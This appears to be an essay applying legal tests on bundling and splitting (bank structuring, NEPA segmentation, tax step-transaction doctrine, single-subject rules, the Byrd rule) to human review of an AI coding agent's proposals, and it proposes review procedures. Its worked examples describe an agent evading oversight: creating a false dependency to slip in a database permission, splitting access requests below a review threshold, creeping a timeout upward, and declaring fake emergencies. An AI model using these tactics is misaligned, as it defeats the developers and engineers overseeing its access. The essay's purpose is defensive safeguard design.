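Any sensible limit on bundling has to allow atomic units, so a proposer can keep a rider by making it look like part of one. Suppose the agent reports that the payment upgrade needs the permission, P. This adds an arrow to P from the version bump and the call edits. The number of working outcomes falls from 24 to 16 because the eight that keep the upgrade without P are no longer allowed.

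If the claim is false, the developer can easily find out by installing the upgrade on a copy of the site without P. But a dependency can be real and still avoidable. The agent might write an installation script that runs under the agent's own account and reads the whole database, although the script needs only a list of the cards that the shop accepts. Without P, the script fails and the upgrade doesn't install, so the test confirms a dependency that the agent itself created.

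The developer therefore needs to know whether the agent could reasonably have written a version that works without P. She can ask for one, or give the task to a second agent that hasn't seen the first version. This takes time, and sometimes the alternative will be worse or impossible. But if the second agent succeeds easily, she has no reason to accept the permission as part of the upgrade. An agent can create such a dependency unintentionally by using the account it already has.

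### Splitting below a threshold

Splitting is useful to a proposer when larger proposals get closer review. American banks must report cash transactions over $10,000 to the government, as Federal Criminal Defense Advocates' *31 U.S. Code § 5324* explains. Someone with $27,000 might make three deposits of $9,000 to avoid a report, which is called *structuring*. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to cause a bank not to file a report, or attempt to, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's copy of the section (2024).

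The offense depends on purpose. A café owner who takes in $9,000 a day and deposits it every evening makes the same three deposits and does nothing wrong. This protects honest customers, but prosecutors have to prove intent. A company that applied the same rule to an agent would have to decide what the agent was trying to do, and the requests alone may not show it.

### Dividing a project before environmental review

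Environmental law depends less on motive. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major actions, such as funding a highway, before taking them. An agency could make those effects look smaller by piecemealing a project, that is, splitting it into parts and assessing each one separately. American lawyers usually call this segmentation.

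The rules for highways, railroads and public transit contain a clear test for improper splitting. *Environmental Impact and Related Procedures* (eCFR, 2025) requires a project to have *independent utility*, meaning it must be usable and worth its cost "even if no additional transportation improvements in the area are made". The project must also connect logical end points and leave open the alternatives for other foreseeable improvements. A bridge that leads to an empty field has no independent utility. A stretch of highway that stops at the edge of a wetland might be useful by itself, but it could still break the rule about alternatives if the next stretch would have to cross the wetland.

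Courts often accept an agency's decision to treat projects separately. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, found four federal appeals that year in which opponents alleged segmentation, and the agencies won all four. In *Gas Transmission Northwest v. FERC*, the federal energy regulator had reviewed a gas project without assessing the replacement of some compressors. The court agreed that the two were "separate, independent projects", not phases of one action. In two of the other cases, the regulator had no authority over the facility that opponents wanted included in the review.

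The US Supreme Court strengthened the agencies' position in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court held that the board should have analyzed the extra drilling the railway would make possible and the refining of the oil elsewhere, since expanding oil production was the railway's "undisputed purpose". The Supreme Court reversed 8–0, holding that the board didn't have to consider projects "separate in time or place" from the railway (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025). It also held that courts must defer to an agency's reasonable choice of where its analysis should stop. Three of the eight justices relied on the narrower ground that the board had no authority to reject the railway because of what its trains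 would carry.

The decision doesn't let a company divide its own railway into short pieces. Other companies would do the drilling and refining, and the board didn't regulate either activity. But Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, warn that the decision may blur the line between separate projects and unlawful segmentation. The Court reasoned that other agencies would review the drilling and refining, but Kranz and Perls reply that the Court gave no evidence for this and that more projects may become exempt from review. Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, argues that the decision would have narrowed the review of the Keystone XL oil pipeline if it had come ten years earlier.

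### Which environmental rules remain

NEPA remains in force, but in 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality removed the government-wide rules for applying it, which the Council had first issued in 1978. The removal became final in January 2026. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that it lacked authority to bind other agencies once President Trump had revoked the order behind the rules. Each agency now relies on its own procedures.

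The independent-utility test still applies to highway, railroad and transit projects. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (2026), which took effect on September 1, made minor technical changes to the rules for those projects and lists no changes to the test.

The main loss is the government-wide requirement to consider *cumulative effects*, meaning a project's effects combined with those of other past, present and foreseeable projects. The definition disappeared with the council's rules. The Department of Transportation says it will still consider all "reasonably foreseeable" effects. But the council tells agencies in nonbinding guidance that they need only consider the "proposed action at hand", according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026).

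Two of the appeals that Danko and colleagues reviewed suggest how much this may matter. Before *Seven County*, one court faulted the Forest Service for not discussing the combined effects of two forest restoration projects. After the decision, another court held that the Bureau of Land Management didn't have to evaluate the effects of a separate project when it removed wild horses from public land.

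A test of independent utility can't replace a review of cumulative effects. Suppose a company builds ten small parking lots along a stream. Each is useful without the others, so each passes the test, but the rainwater from all ten may flood the houses below. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court said an agency must consider proposals together if they affect the same region and are pending at the same time. The company could avoid this joint review by applying for one parking lot a year, so that it never had two proposals pending.

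### Three tests from tax law

Tax courts also recombine transactions that have been split into steps. The Tax Adviser's *Step Transaction Doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's description of a taxpayer who wants to go from point A to point D and stops at B and C only to change the tax. Courts can ignore the unnecessary stops and have used three tests to decide when to.

Under the *end-result test*, a court joins steps that were "really component parts of a single transaction intended from the outset" to reach the final result. The facts of the Seventh Circuit's *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois, Inc. v. C.I.R.* (1982) fit this test. McDonald's wanted to buy out a group of restaurant owners with shares, but the owners wanted cash. In April 1973, the owners accepted shares that McDonald's would help them sell, and in October they sold nearly all the shares. No contract required the sale, so the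 Tax Court treated it as separate from the April merger, but the appeals court joined the two steps.

In that case, McDonald's subsidiaries wanted the steps joined because they would get larger deductions, and the government wanted them kept apart. Later regulations overrode the rule on tax-free mergers that the case depended on, but it remains a good example of a plan that existed without a contract.

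Under the *interdependence test*, a court asks whether one step "would have been fruitless without a completion of the series". The Tenth Circuit's *Associated Wholesale Grocers, Inc. v. United States* (1991) concerned a company that owned 99.97 percent of a supermarket business and wanted to sell one store to its manager. If the company had liquidated the business, it couldn't have claimed a tax loss. Instead, it merged the business into the manager's new company, immediately bought back everything except the one store, and claimed a loss of about $2.35 million.

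Under the merger agreement, the merger would be canceled automatically if the agreement to buy back the assets ended. The court treated this clause as strong evidence that the two steps depended on each other. The second agreement didn't list the assets, which were worth over nine million dollars, but referred to the first. The court joined the steps and denied the loss. The company had a business reason for the merger, to buy out the owners of the remaining 0.03 percent, but the court held that a valid business purpose doesn't prevent it from joining steps.

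Under the *binding-commitment test*, a court joins the steps only if someone who takes the first is legally obliged to take the rest. Courts seldom use it, and it would be easy to avoid by leaving the later steps out of the contract. GiftLaw's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* (2010) describes a family company that gave a conservation trust three options to buy land, one third at a time over three years. The company claimed charitable deductions because the prices were below market value. The government argued that the three sales were a single transaction, citing both a binding commitment and interdependence, and lost.

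The Tax Court disagreed because the trust relied on Congress for money each year and could stop after any purchase. It could buy the second parcel only after the first, and the third only after the second. In a dependency graph, every arrow would run from a later purchase to an earlier one. The first parcel was worth having even if the trust never bought another, so the three sales didn't form an atomic unit.

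### Small permission requests

Suppose the shop's database has 12 tables, and P would have given the agent access to all of them. The shop requires a security engineer to review any request for more than three tables. After the developer refuses P, the agent makes four smaller requests in separate sessions, and she approves each one.

| Day | Tables requested | Stated reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
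| 1 | Orders, payments, refunds | Match refunds to payments | 3 |
| 4 | Products, stock, suppliers | Correct the stock counts | 6 |
| 8 | Customers, addresses, deliveries | Trace late deliveries | 9 |
| 11 | Discount codes, staff accounts, messages | Find unused discount codes | 12 |

By day 11 the agent has all the access she refused, and the engineer hasn't seen any of the four requests. The next table shows whether each legal test would treat them as one.

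| Test | Would it join the requests? |
|---|---|
| Structuring | Only if the agent kept them small to avoid the engineer |
| Independent utility | No, because each is useful alone |
| End result | Only if the agent intended from the start to get all 12 tables |
| Interdependence | No, because none is fruitless without the others |
| Binding commitment | No, because nothing obliges the agent to continue |
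| Cumulative effect | Yes, from the second request |

The tests based on how the steps relate to each other fail here because database access is useful in any amount. They would work better if the agent first asked for a new account with no rights and later asked to add rights to it. That account is useless by itself, so the developer should consider both requests together.

The reasoning in *Seven County* gives little support for treating the four requests as separate, even though they come on different days, because the same agent makes them all and the developer has authority over them all. The decision also leaves agencies free to review more than the minimum, and the developer can do the same.

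### Evasion and drift

The four requests could be a deliberate attempt to get around the refusal or could result from ordinary drift, in which a task grows as new needs appear. A report on refunds might reveal wrong stock counts, and those might lead to a question about late deliveries. The developer may cause the drift by assigning one job after another.

If the agent's records show that it planned to ask for all 12 tables and divided the request after reading the three-table rule, the splitting was deliberate. Requests for tables that the task doesn't need are also suspicious. On day 11, the agent asks for staff accounts and messages, which have no obvious connection with discount codes. Asking for exactly three tables every time is weaker evidence, because the agent may simply be trying to comply with the limit.

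The engineer should review the requests together in either case, because access to 12 tables exposes the same records whatever the agent intended. Intent matters more in deciding what to do afterwards. If the agent drifted, the engineer may only need to remove access it no longer needs, whereas deliberate evasion is a reason to suspend the agent and look for other cases. A team that waited for proof of intent before counting the requests together would miss most drift.

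### Safeguards

The shop can start by applying its limit to the agent's total access instead of to the size of each request. Under the three-table rule, the engineer would see the second request, which brings the total to six tables. If he approves it, six becomes the new baseline, and he sees the total again whenever the agent asks for more.

The choice of baseline matters for other changes too. Suppose the agent can change the retry timeout by up to 10 percent without approval. If the software compares each new value with the previous one, the agent can raise the timeout from 30 seconds to 168 in 20 increases of 9 percent. If the software compares each new value with the last one the developer approved, the second increase needs her approval.

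A reviewer who only counts permissions can miss dangerous combinations. Access to customers' addresses and permission to email people outside the company may each be reasonable, but together they let the agent send the addresses to strangers. The reviewer needs to see what the agent can do with all its permissions combined, as well as how many it has. She should still examine each new permission separately, since even a small set can include one she would never grant.

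Expiry dates help keep the total down. If each permission in the example ended with its task, the agent might never have access to more than three tables at once. But over the two weeks it could still have read all 12 and kept copies, so the shop should record past access as well as current access.

That record has to carry over between sessions. It should cover every agent working for the shop, or several agents could each make one small request. It should also include refusals, so that whoever reviews the day 11 request can see that it would complete the access the developer already refused. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the record.

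When the agent says one part needs another, it should provide evidence, such as the error that appears without the second part and an explanation of why no narrower alternative would work. The developer can also look for connections the agent hasn't mentioned. The Tenth Circuit relied on the timing of the two agreements and on clauses in one that referred to the other. Similarly, if the code in one request uses a permission the agent doesn't have yet, the code and the permission belong in the same review.

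Joining too many requests into one review also causes problems. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court complained that agencies' reviews were getting longer and taking more time to write. A developer who had to reread every earlier request before approving a new one would soon suffer from approval fatigue. One line with the agent's current total and a link to the history would take her much less time to read.

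Finally, someone other than the agent should decide which requests to review together. The transport rules let a project's applicant prepare the environmental documents, but the federal agency must provide guidance and evaluate the documents independently. In *Seven County*, the Court deferred to the board that reviewed the railway, not the company that wanted to build it. The shop could let the agent suggest a grouping, have separate software check it against the record of permissions, and leave the final decision to the developer or the engineer.

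## Settling disputes about where one change ends

Suppose an agent insists that the database permission belongs with the payment upgrade, and the shop's security engineer disagrees. Someone has to decide, and the upgrade may have to wait until they do. American governments settle similar disputes before a vote, during it, or after a law takes effect.

| Procedure | Who may object | Who decides | How fast | In the meantime | Remedy |
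|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado title review | Any registered voter | A three-member board, then the state supreme court | Seven days to object and seven to appeal | Sponsors can't collect signatures until the board sets a title | The sponsors get the measure back and can cut it down |
| Florida advisory opinion | The attorney general must ask for a ruling, and others can argue | The state supreme court | By April 1 of the election year | The measure waits, with its signatures already collected | The whole measure goes on the ballot or stays off |
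| The US Senate's Byrd rule | Any senator | The presiding officer, on the parliamentarian's advice | Usually within days | Work on the rest of the bill continues | The provision comes out and the rest stays |
| Lawsuit | Usually anyone the law harms | A court | Months or years | The law usually stays in force | The court voids the whole law or severs part of it |

### Before the vote

In Colorado, an initiative's sponsors first take it to the state's Title Board, which decides whether it has a single subject and writes the title voters will see. At least two of the board's three members must agree, according to Ballotpedia's *Colorado Title Board*. A voter who disagrees can ask for a rehearing, normally held at the board's next regular meeting, and the loser can then appeal (Colorado Secretary of State's *Initiative Procedures & Guidelines*). Signatures collected before the board sets a title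 don't count. Sponsors may collect signatures during an appeal, but the state will count them only if the court upholds the board (decision published by FindLaw).

The court shortens its briefing deadlines as the election approaches. In the 2025–26 cycle, each side had 20 days for its opening brief and 20 for its answer if the appeal arrived by March 20, but only seven days for each if it arrived after April 10. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Ballot Initiatives* gives this schedule and notes that objectors appeal more often than sponsors.

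The dispute over Initiative #158 shows the whole process. The initiative would have required a statewide vote on most state fees expected to raise more than $100 million in five years. It would also have narrowed the definition of "fee" throughout Colorado law, including for existing fees. The sponsors submitted the final text on October 3, 2025, and the board approved it on October 15. A week later, an objector asked for a rehearing, and on November 5 the board reworded the title but again found that the initiative had a single subject. The state supreme court reversed that decision on March 9, 2026, five months after the sponsors submitted the text.

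The sponsors of the initiative argued that the vote on fees would be meaningless without the new definition of "fee". Chief Justice Márquez (2026), in *In the Matter of the Title, Ballot Title, and Submission Clause*, answered by imagining the initiative without that definition. Courts already had a definition of "fee", and the voting requirement would still work with it. A developer applies the same test when she removes a part from a copy of the code and checks whether the rest still runs.

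The court also had a precedent from 2014, when it approved an initiative that contained only the new definition, in identical words, and held that changing the definition was a subject. Márquez reasoned that #158 had two subjects because it added a voting requirement to the 2014 initiative. The board could have reached the same conclusion from the 2014 decision but didn't, so a record of past rulings doesn't guarantee that anyone will apply them correctly.

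The board isn't always consistent within a single dispute either. TSS Colorado's *Colorado officials again stall progressive income tax ballot initiative* describes how the board approved a graduated income tax proposal, then decided two weeks later that it had more than one subject.

The sponsors of #158 had some protection against losing. Colorado Politics (2026) reported that it was one of nearly two dozen related measures they had proposed. The app companies in Massachusetts similarly submitted nine versions of their initiative. Colorado's constitution (text published by the Colorado Judicial Branch) also lets sponsors remove the extra subject and return to the board without repeating an earlier stage of official review and comment, so losing early sets sponsors back fairly little.

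### Splitting a measure in name only

Losing a dispute about where one change ends does more harm when the loss comes late. In 2026, a group backed by Democrats wanted Colorado to redraw its congressional districts before the usual date. One of its proposals, Initiative #240, combined a temporary change to the redistricting process with a specific new map. The group also submitted the two subjects separately, as #241 and #242, but neither would take effect unless voters passed both.

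On June 29, the Colorado Supreme Court rejected both the combined version and the split version. Law Week Colorado's *Colorado Supreme Court opinions for June 29, 2026* (2026) summarizes the ruling on the split version, which held that an initiative breaks the single-subject rule if it takes effect only when voters pass a separate initiative.

The earlier logroll among three reviewers shows why this kind of split achieves so little. Parts A and B both fail in ordinary separate votes. But if neither takes effect without the other, Reviewer 1 can't vote against B without losing A, which matters more to her. So she votes for both, Reviewer 2 does the same, and both parts pass, just as they would in a single vote.

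The split could also have helped the sponsors. The combined version was a constitutional amendment and needed 55 percent of the vote, while each of the two separate measures needed only a simple majority (Woodruff, 2026, *Colorado Supreme Court blocks 2028 redistricting measures in blow to Democrats*).

The ruling seems too broad for software, because some dependencies run in only one direction. For example, the new tests need the payment upgrade, but the upgrade doesn't need the tests. The developer should be able to answer "yes to the tests, if I accept the upgrade". Setting that condition herself gives her more choice, unlike the sponsors' condition, which reduced the voters' choice.

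The sponsors could try again with two independent measures, but they would probably need to win more than one election in a row (Democracy Docket's *Colorado Supreme Court kills redistricting ballot measures for 2028*). The board holds its last hearing of each cycle no later than the third Wednesday in April, so a ruling in late June left no time to divide the measure again for November. An agent, by contrast, could ask the developer two questions in sequence within a minute.

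### Review after the signatures

Florida's court considers the same question later, after sponsors have collected enough signatures to trigger a review. The attorney general must request an opinion within 30 days of receiving the initiative (Florida Senate's *Initiative petitions* (2025)). The justices must hear interested people and answer by April 1 of the election year (FindLaw's *Florida Constitution--1968 Revision Art. IV, § 10. Attorney General*).

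In 2024, the Florida Supreme Court reviewed an initiative that would have legalized marijuana for adults. One opponent argued that letting people possess marijuana and letting businesses sell it were two subjects. *Advisory Opinion to the Attorney General Re* (Grosshans, 2024) rejected this argument because businesses couldn't reasonably sell a product that it was a crime for customers to possess. The court had accepted a similar combination for medical marijuana in 2015. Two justices dissented, and one of them would have abandoned the court's precedents on the single-subject rule.

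Possession doesn't depend on sales, though, because a state could let people grow and keep marijuana without letting anyone sell it. The argument shows that nobody could sensibly approve sales alone, but a voter might well have wanted possession alone.

The sponsors tried again for the 2026 ballot and said they had collected more than a million signatures. Marijuana Moment's *Florida Attorney General Asks Supreme Court To Review 2026 Marijuana Legalization Ballot* reports their complaint that officials should have started the review months earlier. The attorney general requested an opinion on December 17, 2025, then withdrew the request after an order from the court in February (Florida Attorney General, *Notice of Dismissal*, 2026). The court closed the case without deciding whether the initiative was valid (The Capitolist, *Florida Supreme Court dismisses adult-use marijuana advisory case*,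 2026). State law requires the attorney general to withdraw a request if an initiative no longer qualifies for the ballot.

Reviewing only measures with enough support saves the court from ruling on proposals that will never reach voters. But sponsors may collect a million signatures before learning that they should have divided the measure. An agent that finishes all its work before asking whether the parts belong together takes the same risk.

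### During the vote

Most bills need 60 of the US Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, in which opponents prolong debate to prevent a final vote. A reconciliation bill, a special kind of budget bill, needs only a simple majority, which makes it an attractive place for riders. The Byrd rule, in section 313 of the Congressional Budget Act, is meant to keep riders out. It covers provisions that don't change federal spending or revenue, and those whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other policy.

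Any senator can object to a provision. The presiding officer rules on the objection, almost always following the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan expert on Senate procedure. If the objection succeeds, the provision comes out and the rest of the bill continues. Keeping the provision takes 60 votes, the same support it would have needed without the special procedure.

Most disputes end before anyone objects on the Senate floor. Staff from both parties argue their cases privately to the parliamentarian, and sponsors then remove or rewrite the provisions she advises against. In 2025, Republicans wanted their tax and spending bill to end both the $200 federal tax on gun silencers and the requirement to register them. The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised that this broke the rule. Her advice led the sponsors to split the proposal and keep only the part allowed in the bill,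 so the final law reduced the tax to zero but left the registration requirement in place.

The rule can remove a single line of a bill. On the day of the final vote, the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to the line that named the law the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act", and the presiding officer struck it because a name has no effect on the budget.

The Byrd rule doesn't test whether provisions belong together, so the bill could still combine taxes, health care and immigration enforcement, which all involve money. MacDonough also allowed a version of a moratorium on state AI regulation that applied through conditions on federal broadband funding. The Senate then removed the moratorium by a vote of 99 to 1, but only because senators could still vote on it separately.

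For an agent's proposals, the equivalent would be a list of categories, such as permission changes, that must be proposed separately from other work. The engineer could then reject the permission without delaying the upgrade or debating what "one subject" means. The longer retry timeout would stay in the bundle unless the list also covered timeout changes.

### After the law takes effect

People who had no part in the vote can object through a lawsuit. In *People v. Cervantes* (1999), a man charged with gunrunning in Illinois argued that the state's Safe Neighborhoods Law had more than one subject. The Illinois Supreme Court agreed and struck down the law, which had been in force for almost five years. The court also dismissed the charge, which depended on the law. Gilbert cites a description of the "nationally publicized furor" that followed in the legislature.

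The defendant had little reason to care how legislators had bundled the law's provisions, but the bundling gave him grounds to challenge it. Gilbert found that litigants commonly use the single-subject rule this way. In 210 single-subject cases from Nevada, South Carolina and Utah, 82 percent of the challenges included at least one other legal argument. Letting anyone bring a challenge will expose more violations, but it will also attract people who mainly want to delay or defeat the whole measure.

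In 2023, Nebraska's legislature combined two bills into one law that restricted abortion and medical treatment for transgender minors. CSG Midwest reported that a trial court upheld the law that August because both parts concerned health care. The state supreme court agreed in July 2024, so people affected by the law waited more than a year for a final answer.

North Dakota's courts ruled faster, but the result was more disruptive. Near the end of the 2023 session, the legislature passed a bill that funded parts of the state government and gave legislators more seats on the board of the public employees' retirement system. The board sued, and that fall the state supreme court voided the entire bill. Legislators had to hold a special session in October to keep the services it funded from shutting down. They passed 14 separate measures, including one that changed the retirement board's membership.

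The court had noted that earlier in the year legislators rejected a separate bill to change the board. In October the change passed by itself, even though the earlier rejection had looked like good evidence that it was a rider. Legislators may have changed their minds, or the later version may have been more acceptable, but either way they now had to vote on it openly.

Courts sometimes strike down only part of a law. Ohio's 2019 budget ran to about 2,600 pages, and two of them made it easier for some communities to leave their school district. A district sued in federal court, which severed those two pages and left the rest of the budget in force. Martinsek, Edwards and Paez (2021), who represented the district, write in *One-Subject Rule Strategy Can Defeat Dangerous State Laws* that a public records request helped them. It produced an email in which a local official described working hard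 to get the provision passed. He later testified that the budget had seemed the best place for the provision because legislators had to pass the budget.

### Voiding, severing and dividing

Marshfield argues that courts should consider dividing an initiative instead of removing it from the ballot. A court that finds two subjects has already identified a boundary between them, so it could order a separate vote on each. The single-subject rule doesn't prevent this. The sponsors could defend the initiative as written and ask the court to divide it if they lose.

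He points to *Nevada Judges Association v. Lau* (1996), a case about an initiative to limit the terms of both judges and other officials. Nevada's supreme court ordered the state to present the initiative as two questions the next time it appeared on the ballot, and supplied wording. Voters could then limit legislators' terms without limiting judges' terms.

Marshfield acknowledges that people who signed a petition for the combined measure didn't necessarily support each part, that sponsors might draft carelessly if they expect a court to repair their work, and that some measures are hard to divide. He thinks sponsors should be able to withdraw a measure if they dislike the court's version. These problems are good reasons for caution, but the one about signatures matters less when a full vote follows, because signatures only put a question on the ballot.

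Gilbert makes a case for voiding a whole law when it contains a rider. If courts only sever riders, a legislator has little to lose by attaching one. It may go unnoticed and become law, and if a court removes it, she can attach it to another bill. If courts void the whole law, her colleagues also lose the provisions they worked for, so they have a reason to punish her.

Suppose a sponsor values the main measure at 20 and the rider at 5, and a court has a chance p of finding the rider.

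- If the court severs the rider, attaching it changes her expected gain by 5(1 − p), which is never negative.
- If the court voids everything, attaching it changes her expected gain by 5(1 − p) − 20p, which is negative if p is above 20 percent.

Voiding therefore deters her only if courts are likely enough to find the rider and she can predict how they will rule. Representative Claire Cory of North Dakota told CSG Midwest that the 2023 decision surprised legislators, because similar budget bills had caused no trouble in earlier sessions. Since they didn't expect the penalty, it can't have influenced how they wrote the bill.

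Gilbert doesn't favor voiding in every case. He notes that people may have relied on an old law for years, and that the legislators who attached the rider may have left office. If legislators leave a provision out of a bill's title to hide it from the public, he thinks severance may be the better deterrent, because they lose the provision but remain bound by everything they conceded to get it. He leaves open which remedy is better overall, since that depends on evidence nobody has collected.

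The deterrence argument is weak for agents. If the shop rejects the whole payment upgrade because it contains the permission, the developer loses the upgrade while the agent may lose nothing. An agent that added the permission by accident wasn't weighing the chance of being caught, so dividing the proposal is better in that case. If an agent hid the permission deliberately, the shop can still keep the upgrade and either reduce the agent's access or review its later work more closely.

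### Who has to prove what

Courts usually put the burden on whoever objects. Colorado's supreme court overturns the Title Board only in a clear case, and Florida's rejects an initiative only if it is "clearly and conclusively defective". Ohio requires challengers to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a law is unconstitutional. Gilbert would also require challengers to produce evidence of how the legislature passed the law, because they now need only find a way to describe it as having two subjects.

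How much proof to require depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let S be the harm from wrongly separating parts that belong together, and J the harm from wrongly joining parts that don't. The decider should separate the parts if the probability that they don't belong together is greater than S/(S + J).

| Situation | S | J | Separate if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court that can only void the measure | 10 | 2 | 83% |
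| Court that can divide it | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Developer reviewing an agent's proposal | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. A court that can only void a whole measure should demand strong evidence, because it may destroy something good by mistake. It can demand less if it can divide the measure, since its mistakes then do less harm. For the developer, an unnecessary split usually adds one extra question, assuming that tests catch any break before the code goes live, while an unnecessary bundle can get the database permission approved.

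The agent should have to prove that parts belong together, because it wrote the proposal and is usually in the best position to show why one part needs another. In CSG Midwest's article, the law professor Richard Briffault says he thinks the single-subject rule is easier to justify for ballot measures than for bills, because legislators can take a provision out and voters can't. Developers are in the same position as voters when an approval prompt doesn't let them edit the proposal, which is a related reason to be strict.

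### What AI law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. But the article doesn't specify whether they should decide on each action, a batch of actions or a whole plan.

It comes closest in a rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on an identification until at least two people have separately verified it. The unit is a single identification, so having two people approve a list of 500 names without checking each one wouldn't meet the requirement.

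Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone this to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products. An agent that upgrades a shop's payment library would not ordinarily count as high-risk.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, refers to individual decisions. People can generally ask for human intervention when a company makes a fully automated decision about them with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. This protects the person affected but doesn't specify how the company's own reviewer should divide an agent's work, so companies have to set most of these boundaries themselves.

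### A proposed procedure for AI agents

The following procedure is an untested proposal based on the legal ones. It is mainly for teams, because a lone developer can usually settle a dispute by rejecting the bundle and asking for another version.

1. The agent lists the parts of its proposal and every dependency between them, with evidence for each dependency.
2. Any reviewer can demand a further split without giving a reason. The agent must either make the split or explain why it can't.
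3. If the agent or another reviewer objects, the disputed parts wait. Parts that don't depend on them can go ahead once the reviewers approve them.
4. Someone with no stake in the proposal rules by a fixed deadline, such as four working hours. If no ruling arrives, the parts that someone wanted to split off stay out.
5. The decider records the ruling, the evidence and the reason, and later deciders follow it unless the facts differ.

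The decider answers only whether the remaining parts work without the disputed one and, if they don't, whether the agent could reasonably have written a version in which they do. The reviewers decide whether the disputed part is a good idea. Limiting the decider to these two questions should leave less room for personal preferences, which seem to have influenced judges in unclear cases, although the second question still requires judgment.

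A ruling should divide the bundle into parts, and the reviewers then decide on each one. Approval of the original bundle should not carry over to the parts, just as signing a petition that makes two demands doesn't show support for each demand.

A reviewer who dislikes the upgrade could use the third step to obstruct it by repeatedly demanding splits. The shop can limit each reviewer to one round of demands per proposal, in which they list every split they want. Colorado similarly allows only one motion for rehearing before an appeal.

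### The permission and the timeout

Suppose the engineer demands a split and the agent refuses, pointing to the installation script from the earlier example, which fails without P. The decider confirms that the script fails, so the answer to the first question favors the agent. For the second question, the decider has another agent write a script that uses only the list of accepted cards, and this script works without P. The decider rules that P is separate, so the reviewers can approve the upgrade with the new script before deciding on P.

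The recorded ruling might be that an installation script doesn't justify access to the whole database when a narrower source has the same information. This is specific enough to help with the next upgrade. A ruling that "permissions are never part of an upgrade" would be easier to apply, but wrong when new software needs access to convert old records.

R is easier for the decider because the code runs with or without the longer retry timeout, which makes R a separate change under the first question. The reviewers have a harder task, since a product manager may want R only with the new library. She should be able to approve R on the condition that the payments lead accepts the upgrade. If the lead refuses, her approval lapses and the old timeout stays.

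Colorado's court would reject a pair of initiatives with such a condition, but here a reviewer sets it rather than the proposer. The agent itself shouldn't be able to make the upgrade conditional on approval of R.

### An urgent repair

Suppose attackers are already using a security hole in the old library. If the reviewers can separate the repair from P, the third step works well, because the repair goes ahead and only P waits. The case is harder if the agent says the repair can't work without P. Four hours may be too long to leave the hole open, but a reviewer who gives in accepts the permission for the same reason that Romer and Rosenthal's voters accept an oversized bridge.

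The shop should first apply a stopgap, such as turning off the vulnerable feature, so that waiting does less harm. It can also shorten the deadline to perhaps 15 minutes, as Colorado's court shortens its briefing periods near an election. If there is no stopgap and no ruling in time, the developer could grant access to only the records involved for an hour, with a full ruling afterwards. This should be a last resort, since granting access is only partly reversible.

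A person should decide whether the repair is urgent. If the agent decided, it could shorten the review of any proposal by calling it an emergency. The team should also check later whether its emergencies were real, since a team that uses the faster procedure every week has in effect abandoned the slower one.

### An AI system as the decider

A second AI system could rule on a dispute within minutes at any hour, which would make short deadlines practical. It could remove the disputed part from a copy of the code, run the tests and try to write an alternative. It also has no career or budget that depends on the upgrade.

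The decider may still favor one side. If it is the same model as the agent that wrote the proposal, it could accept the same unnecessary dependency. The agent's explanation could also mislead it, as agents' descriptions misled the models that Kodathala and colleagues tested. The decider should therefore work from the code and its own test results, and treat the agent's explanation as a claim to check.

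Before relying on the decider, the shop can test it by submitting old disputes with known answers, then resubmitting them with the descriptions reworded or another model named as the proposer. If the rulings change, the decider is responding to something other than the dependencies. The shop should include cases where the parts need each other, because otherwise a decider that always orders a split would get a perfect score.

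Even a decider that passes these tests is better suited to the first question than the second. It can observe whether the checkout works without P, but whether an alternative is reasonable depends on how much delay and extra code the shop will accept. An AI system could decide alone when the remaining parts clearly work, and send the other cases to a person with its test results. Any reviewer should also be able to appeal to a person. The disputed part should stay out until that person answers.
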